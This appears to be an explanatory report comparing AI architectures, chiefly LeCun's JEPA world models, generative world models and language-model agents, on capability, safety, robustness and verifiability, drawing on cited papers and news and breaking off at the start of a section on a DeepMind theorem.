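# Are world models necessary for general intelligence? AI architectures compared on safety, robustness and verifiability

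## World models and the five tasks any capable agent must solve

In artificial intelligence (AI), a world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, including how an agent's own actions will change it. For example, given a description of a glass on a table and the action of pushing the glass over the edge, a world model predicts broken glass on the floor. An agent with a world model can compare the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them.

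Researchers disagree about whether machines need world models to reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to solve problems in any field as flexibly as people do. The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are essentially a dead end. Some researchers argue that any general agent will contain a world model, whatever its design. Others expect language models, or agents trained directly to act, to succeed without a separate one. The choice also matters for safety, because engineers can use a separate world model to predict the consequences of an action before the system takes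 it.

### From Craik's small-scale model to a loose term

The idea of a world model predates AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating external processes. In his account, a person reasons by translating an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into an external event, as when an engineer builds a bridge from a design. He used "model" for any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, even if the two look different. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, does not resemble the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the water level at a given place. A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real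 thing.

Craik then applied this to living things. He argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise. He expected such an organism to behave more safely and more competently. He also recognized that a working model is only an analogy and must break down somewhere.

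Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces world models in AI to SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that used a handcrafted model to answer questions about blocks on a tabletop. Handcrafted models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the approach because neural networks could learn approximate models of their environments from experience. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that several of its subfields depend on them entirely.

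The term has since spread beyond its origins. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, found that computer vision researchers often apply it to generators of video or 3D scenes, while language researchers may mean a text-based simulation of a website or a social setting. In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, it means a learned model of how the environment moves from one state to the next, which lets an agent look ahead. A vision researcher may therefore judge a world model by the fidelity of its frames and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves task performance, so progress under one meaning is weak evidence of progress under another.

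Formal definitions differ just as much. The narrowest that *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) records is a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) contrasts NVIDIA's definition, which includes generating video, with that of Danijar Hafner and his colleagues, which emphasises predicting the effects of actions in a compressed internal description. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) confines the term to the physical world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) offers a deliberately weak definition, intended for research into the inner workings of networks, that does not yet cover actions and their results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adopts perhaps the broadest definition, a learned representation of any aspect of an environment's structure, state or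 dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a generative world model to maintain a persistent state. An intervention must change that state in a way that constrains later predictions, and each new observation must revise it. Realistic pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a model does this. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which objects change while out of view. A dog's collar disappears when the dog runs behind a love seat, and when the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa.

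LeCun's definition falls between these extremes. In his Brown lecture, he described a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. This definition includes actions but does not specify whether the output is video frames, words or internal numbers. World models can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit world model is a separate component that engineers can query or replace on its own. An implicit world model is knowledge of the environment's dynamics encoded in a system that has no separate component for it.

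### The agent loop

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. Zhu describes this exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for sequential decisions under incomplete information. Its basic terms are these:

- State (s): the condition of the environment at a given moment, including whatever bears on what happens next.
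- Observation (o): what the agent's sensors or inputs deliver, usually only part of the state.
- Action (a): what the agent does, such as turning a wheel or sending a command to a program.
- History (h): the sequence of observations and actions so far.
- Policy (π): the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history and the task. In symbols, π(a | h, g) is the probability of action a given history h and task g.

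On each turn the agent receives an observation, adds it to the history and selects an action with its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the loop begins again. The transition function describes that move:

P(s′ | s, a)

This is the probability that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For example, if a robot travelling towards a wall brakes, the function might assign 0.98 to stopping short and 0.02 to sliding into the wall. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1.

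An agent can only approximate the environment's transition function, and a world model is such an approximation, learned from data. Because the agent rarely has access to the full state, many world models instead predict the next observation from the history and the action, or the next value of an internal description.

Designers usually express the task as a reward, a number that scores each step. A model-free agent learns a policy directly from reward, or learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. It is not trained to predict what its actions will do. A model-based agent uses a predictive model to plan or to improve its policy.

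### Representing, predicting, remembering, acting, planning

Whatever its architecture, an agent in this loop has to handle five tasks.

Representing means turning raw input into a description the agent can use. A camera image may contain millions of pixel values, most of them irrelevant to the next action. An encoder compresses them into a point in latent space, the network's internal numerical description. Deciding what to keep is difficult. Zhu points out that if an encoder mapped every input to the same constant, the next description would be perfectly predictable but useless. He calls a representation control-sufficient if an agent working from it can perform as well as one working from the full history.

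Predicting means estimating what comes next. A rollout uses each predicted state as the input to the next prediction, so small errors can accumulate. A predictor trained on passive video, without actions as input, averages over whatever the people in the footage happened to do, which limits its use for choosing between actions. Chu and colleagues separate one-step prediction from multi-step simulation, and give a higher rank than either to a system that revises its own model when predictions fail.

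Remembering means keeping track of what the sensors no longer show, such as a person who has walked behind a shelf. In classical engineering, the agent maintains a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the history. It projects the belief forward with the transition function, then uses Bayes' rule to correct it with the new observation. For memory, language models rely largely on their context window, the limited stretch of text they can process at once. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* presents that limit as one of the main arguments against them, and persistent memory is among AMI's stated aims.

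Acting means producing the motor command, sentence or line of code itself. Behaviour cloning, a common method, trains a policy to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Such a policy is known to drift, because a small mistake takes the agent into a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences beforehand. For a robot with a goal description z_g, Zhu writes the problem as a search for the sequence of H actions that minimises

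E[dist(z_{t+H}, z_g)]

which is the expected distance between the predicted description after H steps and the goal. The robot typically executes only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The frequent replanning limits the damage from prediction errors.

The five designs below divide these tasks differently. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a network trained to predict a latent representation of missing or future input rather than the input itself.

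| Design | Representing | Predicting | Remembering | Acting | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | Text, code and tool output as tokens, converted into internal activations | Next token; effects of actions only implicitly, or in words | Context window, plus any external notes or files | Writes text, code or tool calls | Compares options in written reasoning, without a separate predictor |
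| Model-free agent | Whatever features help it earn reward | No training to predict states; a value function may estimate future reward | Recent observations or a recurrent internal state | One pass through the policy | Usually none in operation; training has already favoured some actions |
| Generative world model | Video frames, or a latent description it can turn back into frames | Future observations, ideally for a given action | Earlier frames or a persistent latent state | Needs a policy or planner alongside it | Serves as a simulator for planning or for training a policy |
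| JEPA with planning | Latent description, with no need to reconstruct the input | Future latent descriptions for a given action | Often only the current observation or a short history | Executes the first action of the best sequence | Searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal |
| Hybrid of learned and symbolic or hand-written parts | Learned perception feeds named objects and quantities | Rules, equations or probabilistic programs, often with fitted parameters | Explicit record of objects or a calculated belief | Conventional controller or learned policy | Search or optimisation over the written model |

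Hybrids have the longest engineering history. A control engineer may specify by hand that a vehicle's next state is a fixed matrix times its current state, plus another matrix times the control input, plus noise, and then estimate the two matrices from driving records. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, favours a more ambitious hybrid that combines language with probabilistic programs, which are code that describes how causes produce uncertain effects.

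Real systems also don't fit neatly into the table's categories. World Labs' Marble generates 3D scenes, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates explorable environments. Both companies call their products world models, but *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of the dispute, describes them as a 3D video generator and a video-game simulator. It contrasts them with DeepMind's Dreamer 4, an agent that contains a world model and improves its decisions by trial and error inside it. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of Minecraft. It is trained at the pixel level, but according to Hafner, who led the project, it can make its predictions in an abstract space.

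### One crossing of a warehouse aisle

A hypothetical example, with invented figures, makes the differences easier to follow. A robot carries crates across a warehouse aisle 500 times a day. In 1 crossing out of 100, or about five times a day, a person steps into the aisle while the robot is crossing. The robot has a camera, and at each moment it can continue, slow down or stop.

The designers award 1 point for each delivery and deduct a fraction of a point for delay and 1,000 points for hitting a person. On one crossing, the camera detects movement beside a rack at the edge of the aisle.

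Suppose first that the robot is a model-free agent. It has practised on 10,000 simulated crossings, about 100 of which included a person. After each one, the training procedure adjusted the network to make actions followed by high scores more likely. The network takes the last few camera frames and returns a probability of 0.05 for continuing, 0.05 for slowing and 0.90 for stopping. The robot stops without calculating where a person might be two seconds later. The trade-off between delay and collision was made during training, and the network keeps only the result, so the robot responds quickly. But an engineer who wants to know why it stopped has no forecast to inspect, although the network may encode one implicitly.

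Suppose instead that the robot plans on a world model. Before the movement, its belief that a person is about to step out stands at 1%. In its experience, such movement precedes 90% of the crossings in which someone steps out and 5% of the others. Bayes' rule gives

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

so the belief rises to about 15%. The planner then runs a rollout for each action. If the robot continues and a person steps out, the model predicts a collision, so continuing carries an expected penalty of about 150 points. Slowing prevents all but 1 in 50 of those collisions and still costs about 3 points. Stopping costs half a point in delay. The robot stops, takes another image and finds that the movement came from a loose plastic sheet. Its belief falls, the planner repeats the comparison, and the robot drives on.

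Both robots did the same thing, and both could have gone wrong. If a tall trolley hides the person pushing it, the model-free robot may treat the scene like the empty aisles in its training data. The planning robot may predict that the trolley will stay where it is and drive into it. *General agents need world models* points out that a model-based agent can perform only as well as the fidelity of its model allows. The advantage of an explicit model is that an engineer can replay the rollout and see that the forecast for the trolley was wrong, provided the forecast is in a readable form. A JEPA forecast is a list of latent numbers, which the engineer would need another tool to translate.

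### Three meanings of "necessary"

The statement that world models are necessary for general intelligence can express at least three different claims:

1. A general agent must contain knowledge of its environment's dynamics, in whatever form.
2. A general agent must have a separate component for that knowledge.
3. A general agent must learn that knowledge from sensory data, such as video or touch, and cannot get it from text alone.

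The claim about knowledge is the least demanding, and an implicit world model satisfies it. The model-free robot might meet it if its network encodes how people move through the aisle. The robot could not meet the claim about a separate component, because it has no part that an engineer could query for a prediction. Zidan and colleagues attribute that claim to LeCun, whose proposed design for autonomous machines has a world model as a central module.

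LeCun also holds that training on written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. Mitchell (2023), in *AI’s challenge of understanding the world*, had already described a polarised debate in which one side predicted that machines trained only on language would never come close.

These claims can be separated in practice. Some web agents use a language model as a separate simulator to predict how a page will change after a click, so they have an explicit world model without video or touch. Robot policies such as RT-2 and OpenVLA learn from images and demonstrations but have no separate predictor of what their actions will do. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* relies on this distinction. It holds that sweeping a floor or driving a car requires a conception of the physical world beyond what people can put into words, but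 leaves open whether that conception sits in a formal world model or in a value function. Evidence that a language model has learned some dynamics from text would therefore count against the claim about data, but the case for a separate component would have to be argued on other grounds, such as reliability or ease of inspection.

A world model may not be enough for general intelligence. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses cases from the philosophy of science to question whether the concept of a world model captures human-level understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, expects real benefits from world models but thinks general intelligence has many other dimensions, including metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and does not know.

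### General intelligence, safety, robustness and verifiability

The participants define general intelligence differently. For 蒋, it means intelligence comparable to a person's that can solve problems flexibly in any field and on any task. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines* (2025) stresses the ability to solve new problems quickly under unfamiliar conditions. Zhu defines a generalist agent mathematically, as a single policy that earns high expected reward averaged over many environments and tasks. In a remark to New Scientist that MIT News reproduces, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called it a misconception that intelligence is a single thing or that the brain has a single world model.

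The dispute is partly about which tasks to include. A system limited to text and software fails if the tasks include folding laundry and loading a dishwasher, but it may succeed if they include only work done at a computer. An average over tasks can also hide rare disasters. A warehouse robot that ignored people would still complete 99 crossings out of 100 without incident.

For that reason, capability has to be assessed separately from safety, robustness and verifiability. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a system in use, whether from error, attack or a wrong objective. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate interference. Verifiability is how far people can establish claims about a system's behaviour by proof, measurement or inspection. Proof requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must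 not do. For example, "the robot is careful" would have to be replaced with a statement such as "the robot never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person".

A system can be capable without being robust. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed.

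Robustness does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the warehouse designers had set the collision penalty at 50 points instead of 1,000, and the robot lost 0.6 points each time it slowed down for a crossing. If a person were in the aisle on 1 crossing in 100, a robot that never slowed would lose an average of 0.5 points per crossing, less than one that always slowed. A robot without any warning signal would therefore score better by driving straight through, and it might do so dependably in dust, in poor light and on a wet floor. A robot can also be safe without being robust. If it halts whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar, it may never hurt anyone in the aisle, but it will stop working as soon as someone changes the lighting.

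Verifiability concerns what people can know about the system. If the robot completes 10,000 test crossings without a collision, it may well be safe, but the test cannot establish this when only about 100 crossings involved a person. A robot that hit 3 people in every 100 encounters would still pass about one time in twenty, and at 500 crossings a day it would then hit roughly one person a week. Conversely, a very simple machine can be easy to verify but unsafe. If its entire program is to drive forward until it reaches the far wall, an engineer can prove that it will not stop when a person steps into the aisle.

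## The case for a separate, learned world model

Yann LeCun's argument for world models starts from how little practice people and animals need to learn a new skill. LeCun (2022) points out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems fall short of human reliability even after millions of trials in simulators. He suggests that the teenager relies on a world model acquired long before the first lesson. A person with an everyday grasp of physics can foresee that taking a bend too fast will cause a skid, and so slows down, whereas a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of trials to learn to do the same.

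Babies learn much of how the world works by watching it. In their first months they learn that the world is three-dimensional and that a hidden object still exists, and at around nine months that unsupported objects fall, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). LeCun wants machines to learn in the same order, mostly by observing and only then by acting, because trials in the real world are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

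LeCun also argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he compared a language model's training text with what a child sees. The text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves each carry 10 bytes a second, the child has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text.

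The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes another version of the argument in which the two totals are almost equal. Xing's group, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also objects to counting bytes at all, because much of a video stream is redundant, whereas language is a compressed record of human experience and covers things no camera can film, such as justice or regret. The group notes that models trained on text can write software and solve olympiad mathematics problems, while models trained only on vision and movement have mostly navigated and handled objects. LeCun's argument is stronger on the kind of data than on the amount, because people rarely write down physical details such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills.

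His other reason for a separate world model is that an agent can calculate gradients through it. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would change the score. A computer can calculate gradients through a network but not through the real world, so a model-free agent has to estimate them by trying slightly different actions and comparing the outcomes. If a learned network stands in for the world, the agent can calculate how to improve an action before taking it.

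### Six modules and one planning cycle

LeCun's proposal is a position paper. He credits almost all of its ideas to earlier authors and presents his contribution as a way of assembling them. The agent has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors and extracts what matters for the task.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states, including the results of proposed actions.
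- The cost module rates each state with a single number, where lower is better. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, permanently. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

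In the warehouse example, one planning cycle would run as follows:

1. The perception module encodes the camera image x as a state description, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving on at full speed for two seconds.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. A predicted collision makes the total very large.
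5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, usually by following the gradient, and the robot repeats the simulation until it has a low-cost plan.
6. The robot executes only the first action or the first few, takes a new image and starts again.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve as training data for the critic.

Control engineers have used this procedure, model predictive control, since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function from data. He also expects the fixed part of the cost function to make such agents safe by design, a claim separate from the one about capability.

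Full planning is slow, so the design includes a reactive mode in which a policy turns the state directly into an action. The agent can train this policy to imitate plans it has already worked out, and can then perform a practised skill without using the world model.

Long tasks require planning at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. A high-level model plans to reach the airport and catch a flight. Each predicted state in that plan becomes a goal for a lower-level model, which plans steps such as getting down to the street and finding a taxi. The high-level predictions can extend further into the future because they leave out detail. In 2022, Meta AI acknowledged that much of the architecture was undefined, including how to build the configurator and how exactly to train the critic.

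### How a JEPA learns, and how it can collapse

LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as the world model. He prefers predicting learned representations to predicting pixels because much of what a camera records is unpredictable. A driver has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. A network trained to predict pixels has to account for the leaves, but a JEPA's encoder can leave them out.

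Training uses pairs of inputs, such as two successive segments of video. An encoder turns each segment into a latent description, and a predictor predicts the later description from the earlier one, using the action as an extra input if there is one. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the prediction loss, the distance between the predicted and actual descriptions.

This procedure has a serious flaw if the prediction loss is the only objective, because the encoder produces both the inputs and the targets. If it outputs (0, 0) for every image, the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting (0, 0) too. Researchers call this useless solution "representation collapse".

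Researchers have several ways to stop an encoder from giving every input the same description. Contrastive training adds mismatched pairs and penalises the network for treating them as compatible, but it scales badly as descriptions grow longer. LeCun favours regularisation, which adds penalties for uninformative descriptions. One such method, VICReg, penalises any component that varies too little between inputs and any pair of components that duplicate each other. A constant output has no variance, so it no longer gives the lowest total loss. Other systems take their targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block the prediction loss from adjusting that copy directly. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that researchers don't completely understand why this works.

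A collapsed network also has a low training loss, so a low loss does not show that any of these remedies has worked. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) instead tests whether a simple linear model can recover relevant quantities from the network's latent descriptions of data it has not seen.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), researchers at Meta tested the approach on real robots. They first trained a video encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. The network learned to predict latent descriptions of patches hidden from each clip. This stage used no action data.

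The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor learned to forecast the latent description of the next frame from the current frame and the gripper's position and next movement. The recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels.

The researchers gave the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the goal. At each step the planner sampled 800 candidate actions, predicted the result of each, and measured how far each result was from the latent description of the goal. It then sampled again around the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. The arm executed the resulting action, which could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm, before the planner chose the next one.

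Meta's team compared the system with Octo, a policy without an explicit world model, and Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator. Octo's developers had trained it on more than 1 million robot trajectories, and Meta's team trained it further by behaviour cloning on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came. The team adapted Cosmos to accept actions and used it for planning. They ran ten trials per task in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. The comparison with Cosmos covers only the second laboratory.

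| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not reported | not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
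| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo on every task that involved an object, although the difference was small for moving a held box. It took 16 seconds to plan an action. Cosmos took 4 minutes with a tenth as many samples, so a single pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would have taken over an hour. The success rates are rough because each task had only ten trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%.

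The results also depended on help from the researchers. For picking and placing, they gave the system two photographs as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system moved from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The 62 hours of robot data were in addition to the million hours of video.

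V-JEPA 2-AC tests only part of LeCun's design. It has no configurator, critic or hierarchy, and its only cost function is the distance to a goal image. It also makes a single prediction for each action, although the 2022 proposal calls for a model that can represent several possible futures.

### New JEPA results in 2026

Work in 2026 has made training simpler. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun among the authors, trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw pixels, using a loss with only two terms:

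L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

L_pred is the squared prediction error, Z is a batch of latent descriptions, and λ is the weight of the penalty, normally 0.1. SIGReg measures how far the descriptions differ from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the target along every possible direction matches it as a whole. If the encoder has collapsed, the values along each direction are all the same, so the penalty is large. The method has one setting to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

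The complete model has 15 million parameters and can be trained on a single GPU in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. In simulated tasks, it beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at reaching with a two-jointed arm, but DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in 3D. LeWorldModel did worst on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, possibly because too little varies there for the descriptions to easily fill a many-dimensional Gaussian.

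To test whether the model had learned any physics, the team also measured its surprise, the gap between its prediction and what happened next. Surprise rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place but not when an object changed colour. Planning still works only over short horizons, and the training data has to cover the environment well.

Preventing complete collapse may not be enough for planning. The penalties keep the latent descriptions varied overall, but *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that an encoder can satisfy them and still lose the information about causes and effects that a planner needs. According to *CF-JEPA* (2026), distracting signals that the agent cannot control can also dominate the description. Earlier work on model-based agents also found that models with lower prediction error sometimes led to worse control, and *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy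 for Planning Performance* (2026) examines the same mismatch in LeWorldModel.

Researchers have also begun to build the missing hierarchy. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two 2026 papers on hierarchical planning with latent world models, both co-authored by LeCun. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to self-driving cars.

AMI Labs has not yet shown what its own world models can do. LeCun left Meta only in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company is still researching and building, with no announced products or timetable. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and LeWorldModel lists its authors' affiliations as universities and a Samsung laboratory.

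### The rival: generative world models

Other advocates of world models think LeCun is wrong to give up predicting observations. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 both generate what an agent would see. Maes and colleagues note that once a policy has finished training inside a model like Dreamer 4's, it acts without the model.

The Californian company Odyssey takes an approach similar to Genie 3's. Its Odyssey-3 averaged 63.37 points over four runs on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of physical behaviour in generated video covering fluids, solids, optics, magnetism and heat. The company also published a score of 66.1, but the Russian edition of Inc. (2026) reports that this came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task. The test requires four runs for a record.

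A physics score for video is weak evidence of how well a model can control a robot, so Odyssey's work with robots is more relevant here. Odyssey says that Odyssey-3, paired with a specialised controller, operated several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the robots recovered from failed grasps although the training data contained none. If these claims hold up, generative models may need as little robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC did.

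Meta's comparison with Cosmos is evidence against generative world models, but only limited evidence. Meta was testing its own model, V-JEPA 2, and believed this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Generative models have also advanced since 2025. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, produces up to a minute of video at 1440p, though high resolution doesn't show that a model plans well.

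### Objections to prediction in latent space alone

Xing and colleagues support world models but reject LeCun's way of training them. Their main objection, which they prove formally, is that a collapsed network, one that gives every observation the same description, achieves the lowest possible prediction loss. They then add a decoder, which turns the predicted description back into an observation, and measure the error against what the sensors recorded. A collapsed network now produces the same reconstruction every time, so if the data contains two different outcomes and the decoder can produce both, some other encoder and predictor will have a lower error.

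The proof of collapse applies only to the prediction loss on its own. Working JEPAs add a safeguard, and LeCun included one in his 2022 account of the training. Xing's group anticipated this reply and objected that the safeguards are hard to tune and understand. LeWorldModel weakens that objection because it has only one setting to tune, but the evidence so far comes from small simulated tasks.

Xing's group's deeper objection is that agreement in latent space does not guarantee agreement with the world. If the warehouse robot's encoder ignored glass doors, the robot could predict its own latent descriptions perfectly and still plan a route through a closed door. A decoder would expose the mistake, because the reconstructed image would lack the door. Researchers can also train a decoder afterwards as a check. When Maes and colleagues did so, the decoder recovered the overall scene but only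 partly recovered finer details such as the angle of the gripper.

A model trained to reconstruct images can have a small average pixel error and still miss a distant person, who may occupy fewer pixels than a moving shadow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study of video world models in which training to predict, rather than to reconstruct, made the latent descriptions relevant to action. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a mathematical bound linking a JEPA's training error to the quality of its plans, and reports experiments in which latent prediction stayed robust when observations were unpredictable.

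Uncertainty is another problem. If a person at the edge of the aisle is equally likely to step left or right, a predictor that gives a single answer and minimises squared error will predict the average, which may match neither outcome. Xing and colleagues criticise JEPA for making one deterministic prediction, and the criticism applies to both V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. Versions that predict a range of outcomes exist, but according to the survey, researchers had tested them only in theory and on toy problems.

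Xing's group proposes keeping latent prediction and adding a decoder. In its design, called PAN, a language model handles long-range reasoning and a video generator handles visual detail. *PAN* (2025) treats fine details as unpredictable and requires only that each generated observation be consistent with the predicted state. MBZUAI launched PAN 2 on November 11, 2026. Given an opening scene and a written description of an action, it generates a video of what may happen next, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

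### Do errors multiply with every token?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about reliability. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step sequence succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step sequence almost never does. The slides conclude that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

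The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are independent and cannot be undone. The assumption of independence alone makes a large difference. Suppose a system misunderstands 1 task in 100, gets every step of it wrong, and makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, yet it completes 99% of its tasks.

Correction matters even more. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of spoiling work that was sound, and that once the work is spoiled, each further step has a 20% chance of finding and repairing the fault. The probability that the work is sound at a given moment then settles at

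0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

It stays there whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The chance of an error at one step now depends on what happened before, because a system that has noticed a mistake behaves differently from one that hasn't. LeCun's formula can account for this only if we change what e means. If a later sentence can retract a wrong one, the wrong token has not yet taken the answer outside the set of correct answers, so e is lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

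A system can recover only from errors that it notices and can reverse. When a program fails a test, a language-model agent gets a clear signal and can try again. But a robot cannot undo dropping a glass, and a system that checks its work with the same misconception that caused an error will probably miss it. LeCun's warning still applies in such cases.

LeCun's argument about compounding errors also applies to his own architecture, JEPA. A JEPA feeds each predicted description into the next prediction, and Xing and colleagues conclude that it is autoregressive in the same sense as a language model. V-JEPA 2-AC limits the build-up of errors by taking a new image after every action. The argument therefore favours frequent feedback from the environment over long chains of unchecked steps. Language-model agents can also use such feedback, so the argument gives no special support to a separate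 world model.

### Useful, but necessary?

The experiments show that an explicit world model can be useful and can work with little robot data. The comparison with Octo cannot establish the much stronger claim that a general agent must have one as a separate component. V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo differed in architecture, training method and prior training data, so any of these could explain the gap. A fairer test would give both systems the same video encoder and robot recordings, then let one plan and train the other to act directly. Even if planning clearly won, that would show only that it learned more from that amount of data, since a policy without a world model might catch up with more.

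In LeCun's design, an agent can act without using its world model once it has practised a skill, and Dreamer 4 discards the world model after training. An explicit world model may therefore be a good way to learn skills without being needed to perform them. LeCun would answer that a general agent keeps meeting situations it has not practised and must then plan. That is a reasonable argument for some form of foresight, but an implicit world model could provide that foresight.

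These results do little to test the claim that the knowledge must come from sensory data. V-JEPA 2-AC, Octo and Cosmos all learned from images or video, so their success rates cannot show what a system trained on text would lack. The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours shows that prior knowledge of the physical world makes learning fast. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice could still learn to drive. That inefficiency may be tolerable where practice is easy to repeat, as in software or a good simulator, but it is a much greater obstacle where each failed trial can injure someone.

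## The case that every general agent already contains a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. According to the theorem, such an agent's policy alone contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition function, P(s′ | s, a), to within a calculable error. This holds whether engineers build the agent around a world model or train it to act directly.

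The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, published the conference version as *General agents need world models*. The theorem implies that a general agent cannot avoid the difficulty of learning an accurate model of a complicated environment. Model-free training had seemed to offer a way around that difficulty, in the spirit of Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model.

### A simplified world and a demanding standard

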